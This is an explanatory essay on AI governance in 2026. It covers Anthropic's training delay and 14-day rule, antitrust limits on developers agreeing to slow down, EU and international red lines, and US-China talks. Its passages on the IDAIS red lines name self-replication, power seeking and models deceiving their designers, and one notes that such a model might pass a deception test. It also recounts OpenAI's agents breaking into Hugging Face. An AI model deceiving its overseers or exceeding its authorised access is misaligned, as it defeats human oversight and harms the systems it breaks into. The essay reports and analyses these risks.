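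Anthropic's stock listing, which raised $81.3 billion, gives it a motive to look responsible, but that motive explains the later publicity about the delay better than it explains the delay itself. The company first mentioned the delay among the risks in its share filing, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company that day and many funds had to buy.

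### Can outsiders check the delay and the 14 days?

*Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough, and it has said that it will wait beyond January if necessary. The blog accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a share filing can bring legal trouble. The filing is therefore stronger evidence than an ordinary announcement, but it cannot show that "more than a month" was longer than Anthropic would have needed anyway.

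The 14-day rule is even harder to check. It covers only a model that "advances the frontier", and staff may use that model for safety and security research during the wait. Some of that research, such as finding better ways to monitor a model's reasoning, might also help make future models more capable, and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. One objection in the blog is that Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of what the new model worked on. An embedded evaluator with access to such a log could check compliance, and a short public report from them would answer much of the objection.

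METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gives some idea of how much the rule could matter. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI. If the central figures are right, Anthropic would still move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The rule would slow Anthropic much less than losing AI entirely, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

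The 14-day wait is also at most a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If Anthropic finishes training models about as often as it has released recent Opus models, every 42 to 73 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research between a fifth and a third of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out most or all of the time, so Anthropic would usually have to use an older model to help build each new one. Amodei presents his company's measures as first steps, and by these figures the 14-day rule is a small step.

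### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

Amodei admitted in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts tend to condemn agreements between rivals to produce less, whatever the motive, because customers usually pay more as a result. An agreement among AI developers to delay training their next models could look similar, because customers would wait longer for a better product. A court might instead weigh the benefits against the harm, as courts often do with technical standards.

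Concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition was unreasonable. The argument for pacing AI development comes close to that claim. Agreements about innovation, as well as price, can be unlawful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

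The Sherman Act's ban applies to agreements, so it does not stop Anthropic from delaying its own training. Conditional commitments are harder. In the two-developer game, a developer can safely offer to be careful if its rival signs too, but a prosecutor could describe that offer as an invitation to form a cartel. OpenAI wants common standards partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Such standards would solve the companies' dilemma by removing some of the competition that antitrust law exists to protect. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses.

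There are several ways around the problem:

- **A law.** Companies may lobby together for legislation, and obeying a statutory waiting period is not a private agreement. Amodei's proposal takes this route.
- **A government-sponsored agreement.** The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.
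- **Advance review.** Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits.
- **Joint research and standards.** Federal law reduces the antitrust risk for research ventures and standards bodies. This might cover a common test of perplexity, but probably not a promise to stop at a certain score.

The White House Accord does not by itself exempt companies from the law, since a president's approval cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. Altman said that developers had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that perplexity could be part of that discussion. Developers could legally do much of this work now and leave the binding limit to Congress.

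### Would the rules mainly protect the leaders?

Companies that ask for regulation are also accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Same Song, New Ticker* accuses Amodei of this, arguing that a company that had just raised $81 billion could bear government tests, an embedded evaluator and a wait of up to 90 days much more easily than one trying to reach the frontier with a fraction of the money.

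The critic's best evidence is a draft bill that, Politico reported in October, Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part on state law.

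Amodei's November proposal is stricter. It would let regulators block models under a broader standard, leave states free to go further in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him about state law and liability. An industry trying to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for those two provisions. The change could mean that Anthropic listened to its critics, or that it says one thing to the public and another to legislators. The text of the next bill it supports should help show which.

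The charge also applies more to some rules than others. Tests and audits cost a small company a larger share of its budget, although Amodei would exempt developers that are not near the frontier. Under the speed limit, the company with the best model for AI research gives up the most by waiting to use it. The limit could still help the leaders as a group by making them harder to overtake, which was Karpf's worry about a slowdown.

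The blog also notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have tended to come close to a product launch or a financing event. But these events were so frequent that a warning from Amodei would probably have come close to one even if he had picked the date at random. Between 12 September and 30 November, more than four-fifths of days fell within ten days of the release of Opus 5.5, the share filing, the November releases or the stock listing.

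### Would pacing in one country be enough?

Even a law that bound every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and the AI Futures Project thinks pacing within the United States is not enough. The delays so far have also been short compared with the extra year or two Amodei wanted for safety research. It would take almost nine six-week delays to gain one year.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He wants tighter controls on chips and cooperation with China on safety. But Anthropic itself estimated that better controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. American developers could lose that entire lead if they slowed down by a year or two and Chinese developers did not.

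## Can governments agree on red lines for AI?

A law can slow every developer in a country at once, so a careful company does not fall behind a careless domestic competitor. In the two-developer game, a large enough penalty on both companies would end the dilemma. A company cannot quietly revise a law when a competitor catches up, and obeying the law carries no antitrust risk.

Some of a developer's rivals are abroad, so a government that restrains its own developers has to consider whether other governments will restrain theirs. Governments therefore face much the same incentives to race as the companies, usually with weaker penalties for racing, since no court can fine a great power. So far, they have banned some uses of AI at home and agreed to discuss the rest.

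### What Europe has banned

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known red lines in force. As adopted in 2024, its Article 5 bans eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same end
- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
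- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

A violator can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €3.5 billion. The bans apply to any company that offers such a system in the EU, wherever it is based.

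The EU AI Act's bans on eight practices took effect in February 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible that August. National authorities enforce the bans, but many governments were late in appointing those authorities, and none is known to have fined anyone in the first year. Companies may have been complying, or few officials may have been checking. Most large developers had little to give up, since none of the eight practices is central to selling a chatbot or a coding assistant.

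Article 5 restricts what companies sell and what customers do, but it does not affect how fast anyone develops frontier AI. The Act exempts military and national security uses, as well as research before a product reaches the market.

Another part of the Act comes closer to a red line. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict such a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. This could delay a release, but the Act names no level of ability at which the Commission must intervene. The Commission also has little power over a developer that uses a new model only for its own research outside Europe.

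### Five lines from Beijing

Scientists have proposed limits that would affect development more directly. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five limits:

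- **Replication and improvement.** AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
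- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines.

OpenAI has probably crossed the fourth line already, since it placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity and then released it with added safeguards. The scientists' line would have prohibited the ability itself, but it was not binding.

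The first red line is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a company could let AI do nearly all the work of building a successor as long as a person approved the project and helped a little. The fifth is hard to test because a model that could consistently deceive its designers might also pass a test for deception.

To enforce the limits, the scientists suggested that governments register models and training runs above certain sizes or levels of ability, and that developers be required to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. This condition resembles the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol, but it would put less pressure on the United States and China, whose developers have huge markets at home.

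They also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Gan's model suggests this would help much less than a shared limit on pace.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This account comes from the organisers, and enthusiasm at a private meeting does not commit a government to anything.

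### The deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on international red lines and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the original signatories, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

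The call does not name any red lines. Its organisers offer examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on developing systems that people could not shut down, but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Leaving the choice open probably made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but governments still have to agree on the red lines, which is the hardest part of the work.

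In early December 2026, with less than a month to go, governments are nowhere near such an agreement. The organisers had also described a more modest result for the year, in which the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them. They report that the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, came up at all their workshops, but it is much easier to agree on a list of dangers than on the point at which a developer must stop.

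Some heads of government have moved toward what the organisers wanted. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not define any thresholds. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign it.

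### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts. In September 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

| | **What both sides promised** | **What outsiders can check** |
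|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons, 2024** | People will keep control of decisions to use them | Whether leaders repeat the promise, but not how the command systems work |
| **Dialogue, 2026** | To exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November | Whether officials meet |
| **Incident channel, 2026** | To set one up | Whether it exists, but hardly whether each side reports honestly |

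Both leaders gave up very little by making the nuclear promise, since neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine. It is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a limit on something they did want. The promise also allows AI to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets, and a president with only minutes to decide might simply follow its advice.

The 2026 agreement doesn't require either country to slow down, test a model or disclose anything about its research. The two governments also gave it different names. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. The difference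 does no harm here, but a red line would require the two governments to agree on much harder definitions.

Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The remarks are compatible, because a government can favour human control in general and still oppose any particular limit.

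The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. This might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without slowing AI development in either country. If the two countries later agreed on a limit, they could also use the channel to report suspected violations, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick discovery helps sustain pacing.

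### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons much longer than any other possible red line for AI. Since 2014 they have held talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons about systems that select and attack targets without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026.

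In November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the member countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Activists said that most countries supported work towards a treaty but that military powers, including Russia and the United States, had blocked stronger language.

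The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters of a ban could write their own treaty outside the convention, as the countries that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That treaty has restrained many armies, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on frontier AI would do much less without the United States and China, because few other countries have developers that could win the race.

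A ban on autonomous weapons would also restrict only how AI is used, so it would not slow the training of new models. Even so, the talks are a discouraging precedent. Governments have had more than a decade to consider a danger that is fairly easy to describe, and the countries most interested in the weapons still refuse binding limits. A limit on AI capabilities would be harder to define and would affect their economies as well as their armies.

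### A framework within a year

Two days after the talks ended, Guterres addressed a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked governments to develop "within the next year" a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

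A framework based on principles might contain no red lines. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to complete it. His new date is also about a year later than the one in the Global Call.

The summit paired safety with a promise of shared benefits. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. These pools could persuade poorer countries to support an agreement, as payments persuaded them to support the Montreal Protocol. But they would give no reason to slow down to frontier developers, which already have far more chips than a pool would offer.

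### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20, which represents the world's largest economies, agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The core of it is a single red line, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

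1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors.

The fourth guardrail is largely a positive vision, so Britain is proposing a red line and a vision together. The second and third are the easiest to check, since an inspector can see whether a company reported an incident or let evaluators in. The first is the aim of much safety research, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model meets it. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems,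 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

If governments took that letter and the first guardrail literally, developers would have to stop before building such systems. Burnham has not proposed that. His government plans to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which could show how much the compact would require. The compact could affect the pace of development if the standards include a test that developers must pass before training a more capable model, but companies could comply without slowing down much if the standards cover only reporting and evaluation.

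The G20 includes both the United States and China, which the leaders' statement in September lacked. But its agreements need every member's consent and are not legally binding. G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham himself said that the world could not wait that long to act.

### The case against international red lines

The proposed wording is vague enough that reasonable people could disagree about when a system "unduly" increases its power or what counts as human control. In domestic law, regulators and courts gradually settle what vague words mean. The European Commission, for example, published long guidelines on the practices that Article 5 bans. Rival states have no court that both would trust to do this. They could instead ask a joint technical body to translate each principle into tests and update them, though it would need to work faster than diplomats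 usually do.

Verifying compliance is also difficult, as the Biological Weapons Convention showed. Supporters of red lines reply that frontier training still needs large data centres of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory. Inspectors could count the chips and check them against registered training runs. Finding out what a run was for would be harder, and better algorithms could let developers do more with hardware that inspectors had missed.

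A state that kept its word might lose to one that cheated. The danger depends on how quickly others would detect the cheating. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China and both agree to stop. If China secretly continued at its old pace, it would need a year to catch up. If inspectors discovered this after six months, the United States would still have half its lead and could resume development. If its lead had been only three months, China would have overtaken it before the inspectors found out.

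China would have no such cushion if the United States cheated, so it would have even more reason to demand quick and intrusive inspections. Both governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable laboratories. On the other hand, the alternative to an imperfect agreement is no agreement, which would let a rival race openly without needing to cheat.

The most immediate obstacle is that the US government does not want to slow down. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump asked American companies not to slow down so that they would stay ahead of China. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Associated Press also noted that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security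 Institute gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Other governments can act without the United States. The EU could bar models that fail a common test from its market, and American developers would not want to lose European customers. But this would affect what they sell in Europe more than what they train in the United States, and the US government might retaliate.

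Trump's reason for refusing also suggests that proof of Chinese restraint might change his mind. If the United States is racing mainly because it expects China to race, its position resembles an assurance game, and inspections that proved China was holding back would remove its main reason to hurry. Xi has publicly endorsed human control, so American officials could use the new dialogue to ask which inspections he would accept. But if the US government wants dominance for its own sake, as its AI Action Plan suggests, Chinese restraint would only make it easier for the United States to win.
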